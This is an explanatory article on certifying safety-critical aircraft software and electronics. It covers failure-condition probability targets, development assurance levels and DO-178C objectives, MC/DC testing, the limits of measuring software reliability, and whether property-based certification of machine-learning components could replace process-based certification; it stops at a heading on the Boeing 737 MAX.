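# Process-based and property-based certification of safety-critical systems, and the problem of showing that a set of properties is complete

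## What is certification, and what separates the two approaches?

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product's design meets the applicable safety rules. A new airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has made that finding. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The manufacturer, known as the applicant, must produce the evidence, and the authority decides whether it is good enough.

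For software and electronics, much of the certification evidence concerns how the applicant worked, including what plans it followed, how it checked the requirements and which tests it ran. The alternative is to check whether the finished product has a stated set of properties. To see what would change, one has to understand the existing system, and the rules for large aeroplanes are a good example of it.

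### From regulation to means of compliance

The American rules for large aeroplanes are in part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, and the European ones are in CS-25. The two authorities try to keep them aligned. Section 25.1309 of both governs most of the systems on board. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) set the current American text. It requires equipment that matters for safety to perform as intended under the aeroplane's operating and environmental conditions. All other equipment, whether working or broken, must not endanger the aeroplane or interfere with the equipment that matters for safety. Further paragraphs limit the probability of dangerous failures and forbid designs in which a single failure leads to catastrophe.

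General rules of this kind apply to a particular aeroplane through its certification basis, which is the set of regulations and special conditions that the aeroplane must be shown to meet. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the agency starts from the specifications in force on the date of application. It prescribes special conditions where those specifications are inadequate because the design has novel features, the intended use is unconventional, or experience with similar products has revealed a danger. A special condition must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. If the design cannot literally meet a specification, the agency may also accept an alternative, provided that other features compensate.

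Section 25.1309 does not prescribe a programming method, test campaign or development process, so the applicant needs a means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. The FAA's advisory circular for the section, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes "acceptable means, but not the only means", and an applicant may propose others. The circular also refers to documents written by industry bodies, including ARP4754 for the development of aircraft and systems, ARP4761 for safety assessment, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. The newest edition of ARP4754 is SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), numbered ED-79B in Europe.

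A means of compliance can be much simpler than a development standard. For flight deck design, the guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* lists drawings, calculations, evaluations with pilots, and tests among the means. If a new aeroplane has the same windows as an existing one, a written statement of similarity may be enough to show compliance with the rule on the pilots' view.

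Process-based and property-based certification differ in their means of compliance, the accepted ways of showing that a product meets a regulation. An authority can accept a new means of compliance without changing the regulation. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) expected that the kind of machine learning they surveyed would need new or adapted means of compliance but no change to the regulation.

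### Failure conditions and the figure of one in a billion

Safety assessment under section 25.1309 begins with failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants that failures or errors cause or contribute to, regardless of what went wrong inside the equipment. In the FAA circular's example, a system that predicts windshear may have complex software, but its potential failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. The applicant assigns each failure condition to one of five severity classes, and the class determines how improbable the condition has to be.

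| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
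| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

A condition is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type.

The last figure in the table, one in a billion, is the best known number in the field and people often misread it as a limit for the whole aircraft. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the design of systems accounted for a tenth of such accidents. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aeroplane proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were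 no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A hypothetical but plausible fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 60,000 hours, would accumulate 60 million flight hours. A condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average in the life of the fleet, which fits the verbal definition. A hundred such conditions would produce six catastrophes on average. The FAA has kept the values because aeroplanes designed under both them and the qualitative rules have had an acceptable record in service. It does not treat the values as expected or target accident rates.

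Those qualitative rules matter because a low calculated probability is not enough on its own. A calculated 10⁻⁹ does not help an applicant if relevant experience indicates that the failure condition can occur, and it generally does not excuse a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure may be.

### Errors and development assurance levels

Probabilities of this sort suit parts that wear out or break. For example, an engineer can estimate a pump's failure rate from service data. By contrast, a mistake in a requirement or a line of code is present in every aeroplane of the type from the first flight, and causes harm whenever the right circumstances arise. The FAA therefore distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation.

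Engineers used to find development errors by testing a system exhaustively or inspecting it directly. The FAA still regards this as suitable for simple systems. For highly integrated or complex systems, either nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, or the number of tests becomes unmanageable. The accepted substitute is development assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give confidence that development errors have been found and corrected. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) uses nearly the same definition and sets the standard at an "adequate level" of confidence. The activities support a judgement that enough has been done, but the result has no probability attached.

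The amount of assurance required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Development assurance levels (DALs) run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. The applicant first examines what would happen if each function of the aircraft were lost or malfunctioned, then assigns levels based on those effects. The system's architecture can change the levels, because a redundant design may prevent one faulty element from causing the worst effect. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the applicant proposes the levels in its certification plan and must justify them.

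Showing that an aeroplane system meets section 25.1309 takes both failure analysis, which covers parts that break, and development assurance, which covers mistakes people make during development. The dispute between process-based and property-based certification is mostly about how to address those mistakes.

### The two approaches

The definitions in common use come from the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). Specialists from the aircraft, railway and car industries wrote it as part of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning.

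In process-based certification, the applicant completes a predefined development assurance process to provide assurance that the product complies with its certification basis. Most current standards take this approach. In property-based certification, the applicant provides that assurance by demonstrating that the product has a predefined set of properties.

To certify the software of an aircraft braking system under a process-based standard, the applicant would show that it planned the work, captured and reviewed the requirements, wrote the code, tested it against the requirements and kept records throughout, all with the rigour the DAL requires. The authority would infer from this that the software is fit to fly. Under a property-based scheme, the applicant could organise the work as it liked but would have to show directly that the software has each property on the list. The authority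 would base its decision on that evidence.

In practice the two approaches overlap, and Delseny and colleagues expect a future framework for machine learning to follow either one or combine them. A process already produces facts about the product, such as test results, and an applicant may demonstrate a property during an ordinary process step like verification. The evidence for a property also has to come from a process that others can trust. The approaches differ in the premise from which the authority concludes that the product complies.

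According to the white paper, it is hard to prove that the selected set of properties completely covers the certification objectives, which are what an applicant must show to establish that the product meets its certification basis. In 2021 the group saw no clear consensus on an acceptable set.

### What a machine-learning component is

The DEEL group took up the question because the existing process standards had not been written for machine learning. Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine-learning component's behaviour comes from data. In the form that both Delseny's group and Vidot's examined, engineers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as camera images marked with the position of a runway. A training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its answers come close to the labels. The engineers tune the model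 on further examples, test it on others that they have held back, and then freeze its parameters so that it does not go on learning in flight.

Such a component also needs an operational design domain, the set of operating conditions for which it is designed. For a runway detector, these would include weather, light and the peculiarities of the camera. Vidot and colleagues explain that nobody can write down every way a runway may appear, so engineers rely on images, perhaps millions, to complete the requirements. The engineers must therefore describe the domain thoroughly and show that the images represent it.

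### Three meanings of "property"

Writers on certification use "property" for things of very different kinds, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The Overarching Properties are the most general. They came out of an initiative that the FAA began in 2016 to find a minimum set of properties that would be enough to certify a product shown to have them all. The three properties, Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, are meant to apply to any airborne product, whatever technology it uses. Delseny and colleagues considered them too abstract to serve as a means of compliance without further refinement.

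A component can have qualities such as robustness and explainability to varying degrees. Delseny et al. define robustness broadly, as the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. They consider their list of such qualities necessary but not sufficient.

Some properties are precise statements about a component's behaviour that are either true or false. The white paper's example is a neural network for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid a collision. The network takes up about 3 megabytes and replaces 2 gigabytes of lookup tables. Researchers used a mathematical method called Reluplex to verify, for example, that the network gives no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. Such a proof holds for every input the statement covers, which testing cannot achieve. But Reluplex can handle only statements that engineers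 can express with linear combinations of variables, and these cover a fraction of what one would want to know about a collision avoidance system.

A quality can sometimes be stated this precisely. For example, one can require a network that sorts inputs into categories to give the same answer for any two inputs x and x′ whenever ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, where δ is a small fixed distance. A verifier can try to prove that the network meets this requirement. A proof would be useful evidence of robustness, but it would not show whether the answer is right or whether the network copes with changes to the input larger than δ.

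### The assurance argument and the question of coverage

These different kinds of evidence need an argument to connect them to a conclusion. An assurance argument, also called an assurance case, sets out the claims about a product, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that links the evidence to the claims. Railways have long used a version of this. Delseny and colleagues report that a signalling or control system needs an independent assessment of its "Safety Case" before anyone can consider an application for safety approval.

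An example shows why the reasoning has to be written out. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two hydraulic channels to fail during the same one-hour flight, and that service data give each channel a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻¹⁰, which is well within the limit. But this is valid only if the channels fail independently, and the service data for each channel alone do not establish that. If the applicant cannot show independence, the FAA counts the two failures as one, and the design violates the rule against single failures regardless of the calculated probability. In an assurance argument, independence would be an explicit claim that requires evidence.

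Property-based certification relies on a similar unstated claim. The applicant must show that the product has each property on the list (possession), but the approval also assumes that any product with all those properties meets every certification objective (coverage). If the list is missing something, an applicant could prove possession and still leave a requirement of the certification basis unmet. This raises the question of how to show that the list is complete.

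## How does process-based certification work?

In civil aviation, process-based certification starts with the aircraft's functions. ARP4754B covers the work of turning these into requirements for each piece of software and hardware, and DO-178C covers the software itself. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance if the applicant satisfies all the objectives for the software's level and produces the associated records.

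As an example, suppose a manufacturer is developing a system to warn pilots when they descend too low on the approach to an airport.

### From hazard to system requirement

The engineers start with the function, which is to warn the crew of a descent below a minimum altitude, and ask what would happen if it failed. The alert might sound for no reason, or it might stay silent when the crew needed it. A real crew would have other instruments and warnings, but suppose this crew relies on the alert alone. If it stayed silent in cloud, they might fly into the ground, so the safety assessors classify a missing alert as catastrophic.

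The designers install two computers so that the alert still works if one breaks. But both run the same program, and a mistake in it could stop both from giving the alert. The redundancy therefore does not justify lowering the software's level, and the assessors assign it level A.

The engineers then write a system requirement: while the alert is armed, the system must warn the crew if the aircraft is below the selected minimum altitude, or will be in five seconds at its present vertical speed. Under ARP4754B they have to validate this requirement, by checking that it is correct and complete, and later verify that the finished system meets it. Validation would include asking whether five seconds gives a crew enough time to react, because the software team will build and test to whatever figure the requirement contains.

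### What DO-178C requires at each level

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which state what the applicant must show, for example that the software's requirements comply with the system's. It also describes activities for meeting them, but *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, points out that the applicant may propose others. Teams may also choose how to organise their work. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a company that met the level A objectives while working in short, repeated cycles, although the industry has traditionally finished each phase before starting the next.

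The number of objectives depends on the level. Some objectives also require independence, which for verification means that someone other than an item's author checks it.

| Level | Objectives | Needing independence | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions, and modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statements |
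| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Umer gives the same totals, which match the objectives Holloway and Graydon set out. Level B adds seven objectives to level C: three on compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three on whether requirements and code can be verified, and one on decision coverage. Level A adds two more, one for a stricter form of coverage and one for checking instructions added by the compiler. Level D's 26 objectives consist of 2 for planning, 4 for development, 3 for checking the software's requirements, 5 for the finished program and its data, 1 for test coverage, 6 for configuration management, 2 for quality assurance and 3 for dealings with the authority.

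The independence figures can be checked in the same way. Holloway and Graydon list 13 verification objectives that need independence at level B. The other five objectives in the level B figure concern quality assurance, which is always independent of the developers. Only two quality assurance objectives apply at level D, and they are the only objectives at that level that need independence.

An applicant cannot treat the tables of objectives as a complete checklist, because they do not contain everything that DO-178C requires (*Beyond Tradition*, 2023).

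### Planning, requirements and code

Before development starts, the team writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to explain to the authority how it intends to comply. Four more plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. At level A the team also needs written standards for its requirements, design and code.

The team then turns the system requirement into high-level requirements, which describe what the program as a whole must do. One of these, HLR-12, might require the software to switch on the alert when it is armed and either the measured altitude or the altitude predicted for five seconds later is below the minimum. Reviewers check, among other things, that HLR-12 complies with the system requirement, is consistent with the other requirements and is precise enough to test.

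*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of level B software that steers drones away from other aircraft. The team modelled the software's high-level requirements in Alloy, a tool that searches for cases in which a stated rule fails. Alloy found a case in which the software would identify a threat but not manoeuvre to avoid it. One requirement did not specify when a manoeuvre had to start, and another did not set priorities among several threats. The team rewrote both, added two more detailed requirements and checked the model again before writing any code. Alloy found no further counterexample.

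In the next step, design, the team divides the program into components and writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. For the altitude alert, LLR-47 might define the predicted altitude as the measured altitude minus the rate of descent multiplied by five seconds. The programmer turns these requirements into source code, which a compiler turns into the executable object code that the aircraft's computer will run.

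Sometimes the software team needs behaviour that no higher requirement specifies. If altimeter readings fluctuate, for example, the designers may decide to average them over half a second, which slightly delays the alert. Under DO-178C, the averaging is a derived requirement. The team must record the reason for the requirement and send the requirement to the people responsible for the system and its safety, who can judge whether the delay is acceptable. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) instructs the agency's engineers to look for evidence that the team has done this.

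### Verification and traceability

*Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, by the programming-tool company AdaCore, describes verification as a series of filters. Reviewers compare each product of the development with the one before it. Testers then run the program, basing every test on a requirement and including abnormal inputs, such as a missing altimeter signal.

One test of HLR-12 could set the minimum at 1,000 feet and simulate an aircraft at 1,050 feet, descending at 20 feet per second. The predicted altitude is 950 feet, so the alert should sound. The documents from this test are a written case with the expected result, a procedure for running it and a record of what happened.

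Mathematical proof can replace some of this testing. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a supplement to DO-178C allows formal analysis to satisfy most of the objectives for the executable code. The applicant must still test that the code works on the actual computer.

Trace data connect all these items. In the example, they link the system requirement to HLR-12, HLR-12 to LLR-47, and LLR-47 to the lines of code that implement it. They also link each requirement to its tests, and each test to its result. When an engineer follows the links down from the system requirement, a missing link shows that nobody has implemented or tested something. When the engineer follows them up from the code, a missing link shows either behaviour that no requirement calls for or a derived requirement that the safety assessors need to see.

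A trace link shows that two items belong together, but it does not show that either is right. If the programmer wrote a plus sign where LLR-47 has a minus, the code would still trace to LLR-47. A reviewer or a test has to find the mistake.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage is the share of the program that the tests have exercised. It does not measure whether a list of objectives is complete. After running the tests based on requirements, the team looks for code that none of them reached. The cause may be a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that does not belong in the program, which the team should normally remove. Some code is deliberately inactive, for instance because it serves equipment that this aircraft does not carry, and the team must then show that nothing can activate it by accident. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that only tests based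 on requirements count. A test written just to run an unreached line would raise the coverage figure without explaining why no requirement had led to that line.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement. Decision coverage also requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, known as MC/DC, in which the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The decision in the altitude alert has three conditions:

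alert = armed AND (below minimum now OR below minimum in five seconds)

Four tests are enough for MC/DC. The minimum altitude is 1,000 feet in all of them.

| Test | Armed | Altitude and vertical speed | Below now | Below in five seconds | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 980 ft, climbing at 20 ft/s | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | 980 ft, climbing at 20 ft/s | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | 1,050 ft, level | No | No | No |
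| 4 | Yes | 1,050 ft, descending at 20 ft/s | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the alert is armed, so they show that arming affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the present altitude, and tests 3 and 4 for the predicted altitude. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four. The difference grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

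Suppose the programmer did write the plus sign. Tests 1, 2 and 3 would all pass and achieve full statement and decision coverage. But in test 4 the program would predict 1,150 feet and stay silent. Without test 4 the team would not achieve MC/DC, which level A requires, so they would have to notice that no test had tried the prediction on its own.

MC/DC is much less helpful for finding missing code. If the programmer forgot the prediction, the decision would have only two conditions, and tests 1, 2 and 3 would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program. The team would have to find the omission through the trace from HLR-12 or a test written from that requirement.

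From level C upwards, the tests must also exercise the ways components pass data and control to one another. At level A, the team must check any instructions in the executable that do not trace directly to the source code, because a compiler or another tool may have added them.

### Configuration management, quality assurance and the level D version

When test 4 fails, the tester files a problem report. The programmer corrects the sign, which creates a new version of the code, and the team works out which reviews and tests it has to repeat. Configuration management tracks these steps, labels every version, controls changes and preserves what the team would need to rebuild an old version exactly. Without it, nobody could be sure that the program in the aircraft was the one that passed the tests.

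Quality assurance staff check that the team followed its approved plans and that the software is ready for release. The applicant then sends the authority a Software Accomplishment Summary, which reports how the finished work compares with the original plan.

If another system gave an independent warning, the safety assessors might classify a missing alert as minor and assign the software level D. The table compares the evidence for the two levels.

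| Step | Records at level A | Difference at level D |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and level | Safety assessment, validated system requirement | Same kind of record, with a milder classification |
| Planning | Five plans and three development standards; 7 objectives | Plans, but no required standards; 2 objectives |
| High-level requirements | HLR-12 and the results of seven kinds of check | Three kinds of check, with no independence |
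| Design and code | Design description with LLR-47, source code, review results | No low-level requirements or source code needed as evidence |
| Testing | Cases, procedures, results and trace data for HLR-12 and LLR-47 | Tests of HLR-12 only |
| Structural coverage | Analysis up to MC/DC | None |
| Configuration management | Configuration index, problem reports, change records | Same 6 objectives, with looser control of some records |
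| Quality assurance | Audit records and conformity review; 5 objectives | 2 objectives |

The previous edition of the standard required low-level requirements and source code at level D, but almost none of its objectives required anyone to verify them. Dropping both from level D has made it easier to use commercial software whose seller will not release the source code.

### Why regulators do not ask for a measured failure rate

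This process produces a great deal of evidence, but no estimate of how often the alert will fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could measure a failure rate as low as aviation needs by running the finished software. They accepted that software failures can be treated as random events with a rate, because software in use receives unpredictable inputs, some of which may trigger a mistake.

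Suppose that the software has a constant failure rate λ and runs for t hours. The probability that it does not fail in that time is e^(−λt). If it does not fail, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on a single test rig or 340 years on a thousand rigs. Experience in service would not be enough either. Even if the fleet imagined earlier flew its whole life of 60 million hours without a failure, the bound would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times too high.

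Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by calculating how confident an observer should be in software that has run without failing. If the observer has no prior knowledge and sees the software run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours. Strong prior confidence would shorten the test, but then most of the conclusion would come from that confidence. In their example, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must already believe in the million-hour figure before the test.

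Engineers can also use the failures they find and correct to predict how reliability will improve. Improvement slows as testing goes on, because the mistakes that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six experimental programs and calculated that finding just the last mistake that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. A correction may also introduce a new mistake, and only another long run without failure could rule that out.

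Another approach is for separate teams to write versions of the same program, which then vote on the output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testing cannot establish independence at the low failure rates aviation requires, because shared failures could be far too frequent to be safe and still not appear in a century of testing.

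Measurement is still possible for some software. By Butler and Finelli's figures, testing a system that receives only one input a day would take about 16 months if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. A flight control system, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs a second. Measurement is also easier when the reliability target is less demanding. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the same 3/t rule, about 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that where measurement is possible, an applicant who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

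The committees behind DO-178 considered numerical limits on the probability of errors in airborne software but rejected them because, according to a passage quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, no method then available gave estimates trustworthy enough for certification. The current edition still offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, for much the same reason. Regulators therefore rely on development assurance. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that the failure rate could not be demonstrated, but thought guidelines on good practice fell far short of providing the assurance needed.

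## How much does a well-run process say about the product?

Under DO-178C, an authority infers that software is safe largely from records of its development, but the standard contains little of the reasoning behind that inference. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed that reasoning as an assurance argument. They used the standard's own wording wherever they could, did not guess at reasons missing from the text, and finished the argument before judging it.

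### The argument implicit in DO-178C

In their reconstruction, the top claim is that the software does what it is meant to do and is safe enough. At level D, this claim rests on the premises that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements and that the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. A refinement adds detail without dropping any of the original requirements.

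Both premises are about correctness, but the conclusion is about safety. A program can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous. Correctness implies safety only if the requirements include everything the software must do or avoid for the system to be safe, and DO-178C does not require the software team to establish that they do. The argument relies on a separate safety assessment to get the system requirements right and to examine any derived requirements the team adds later.

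Suppose that crews who hear the altitude alert need eight seconds to recover, but the system requirement allows only five. The applicant could meet all the level A objectives and the aircraft could still hit the ground. The argument also depends on the safety assessors choosing the right level. If they wrongly chose level D for the alert, the team would have far fewer objectives to meet and would be more likely to miss a critical error.

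Holloway and Graydon put the objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance in a second argument, about whether the evidence of correctness deserves confidence. All the differences between level B and level A concern this confidence, so going from B to A adds nothing to the main argument. On this reading, level A software need not have any property that level B software lacks, but the authority has more reason to believe that it is correct.

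At many steps, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why the evidence was enough. At level D, an applicant shows that the high-level requirements refine the system requirements by showing that they comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. At level C, the applicant must also show that the high-level requirements are verifiable, that they follow the team's standards and that their algorithms are accurate. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why level C needs these extra checks and level D does not. The committee behind the standard had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each objective should apply to. Holloway and Graydon also noticed that no objective directly requires anyone to show that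 the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

Replacing a step in a process is harder when nobody recorded the reasons for it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives MC/DC as an example. Its obvious purpose is to ensure that tests exercise the code thoroughly. It also requires detailed requirements, because the tests have to come from them and a team can achieve MC/DC only if they are about as detailed as the code. The analysis also exposes code that no requirement-based test can reach. A new technique might test the code just as thoroughly without having either of these other effects.

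Holloway and Graydon judged the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, provided that a sound safety assessment accompanies them. They thought nobody could judge the more detailed steps without the records of an actual project, which they took as support for the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products.

### The safety record

Certified airborne software has a very good record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, pointed out that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure. (A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.) DO-178C, the next edition of the standard, updates DO-178B rather than rewriting it. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby notes that enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which would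 be impossible without software, have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

It is hard to say how much of this record is due to the standard. Rushby lists several other likely causes. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and later rules reflect their findings. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. Few companies build their systems, and most of those have long experience, a strong safety culture and a history of working closely with manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. Company engineers approved by the FAA do much of the oversight, and they know the systems from the inside. Rushby worried that outsourcing to firms without this background was weakening several of these protections.

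Pilots have also made up for faulty software. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005. An accelerometer had failed, but a software flaw kept the unit that used it from rechecking its status after a restart. The pilot received contradictory indications that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was close to a stall. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the automatic throttle made the plane climb 2,000 feet, but the plane returned to Perth and landed safely. Daniels took this incident as a sign that aviation had relied less on automation than people supposed. He also saw growing evidence that crews were becoming less able to cope when automation fails.

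Daniels found no public data on how many defects remain in level A software, on how the levels differ, or on what any single objective contributes. He proposed an experiment on an existing open-source program. One team would verify it to level D, and another would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. Counting the defects they found and the effort they spent would show what each level adds. He warned that without such data, a company trying to save money could drop an objective that matters.

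### From correctness to a failure rate

The safety rules allow a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C's objectives are about correctness. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. Rushby adopts an answer that Bertolino and Strigini, and separately Littlewood, had developed. On their account, the work done under the standard is evidence that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because it depends on what the requirements should have been and not on what the team wrote down. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is not:

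P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Higher assurance levels are meant to reduce the probability that the software is imperfect. In nuclear protection systems, assessors assume the software is imperfect and typically use extensive random testing to show that its probability of failure is below 10⁻³. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software is certain to fail, so it relies entirely on development assurance, and meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ would require near certainty that the software is perfect.

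Rushby doubted that DO-178B delivers this. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several other incidents, and the programs involved had been in service for far less than a billion hours. He thought the overall failure rate of recent software might be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, although they take no credit for this under the standard. That testing might put the second factor below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives roughly one chance in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) that a level A program is imperfect. Rushby calls this only a sketch. Both inputs are his judgements, and the formula ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per demand. Still, if he is roughly right, the good record depends on whole-aircraft testing as well as on the software process.

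### Static analysis of finished software

Another way to assess a process is to examine the programs it produces. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports on British static analysis reviews of software for military aircraft. Static analysis means examining a program without running it, for example to find variables that it reads before they have a value. The systems included flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes, and ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code.

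The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software, although level A requires much more demanding structural coverage. They also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels. Structural coverage analysis should reveal dead code, so some teams seem to have completed the analysis without getting its full benefit.

The comparison is limited evidence against assurance levels. German did not give counts for each level, so we cannot tell how large a difference the study could have detected. According to Rushby, DO-178B had 66 objectives for level A and 65 for level B, so comparing those two levels is a poor test of whether the level matters. The result does not show whether level A software is better than level D software. Also, only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, so an anomaly is not necessarily a dangerous fault.

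The differences between programming languages were much larger. Analysts found on average one anomaly in every 6 to 38 lines of C, one in 40 lines of Ada, and one in 250 lines of SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for critical software. This was not a controlled experiment, since the systems differed. Some of the gap may also reflect how much there was to check, as German mentions about 220 suggested coding rules for C and about 80 for one version of Ada. Still, the figures suggest that a choice about the product itself, such as its programming language, can affect its quality more than the step from level B to level A. German concluded more narrowly that even the most extensive testing leaves behind anomalies that static analysis can find.

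### Errors in the requirements

Static analysis cannot show that the requirements were right, and the most serious problems seem to come from wrong requirements. From incident reports and anecdotal evidence, Rushby concluded that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. In a compendium of computer-related incidents with commercial aircraft, Daniels found that in most cases the software had correctly implemented a requirement that was unsafe in some unforeseen situation.

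One of his examples is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the engineers had recognised that reverse thrust must not come on in flight and had written requirements to prevent it. Those requirements were unsafe for this landing, so checking the code against them would not have helped. Heimdahl and colleagues argue that it was for system engineers to decide whether the pilot or the software should have the final say.

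Incident reports leave out the coding errors that testers find, so they do not show that programmers rarely make mistakes. They do suggest that reviews and tests under DO-178B catch most of the coding mistakes that matter, while wrong requirements get through more often. This fits Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, in which the software process checks the program against its requirements but relies on others for those requirements. Rushby thought the weak point might be the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements, even though DO-178B has objectives for that step.

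Better analysis of the requirements may therefore be worth more than further checks on the code. Heimdahl's team analyzed the requirements of a flight guidance system using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for control actions that would be dangerous in some circumstances, including when every component works as specified. This method revealed three times as many safety problems in the requirements as fault tree analysis, the traditional technique, in which engineers work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it. This was a single comparison, and Leveson, a member of the team, had developed the newer method.

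### The Boeing 737 MAX

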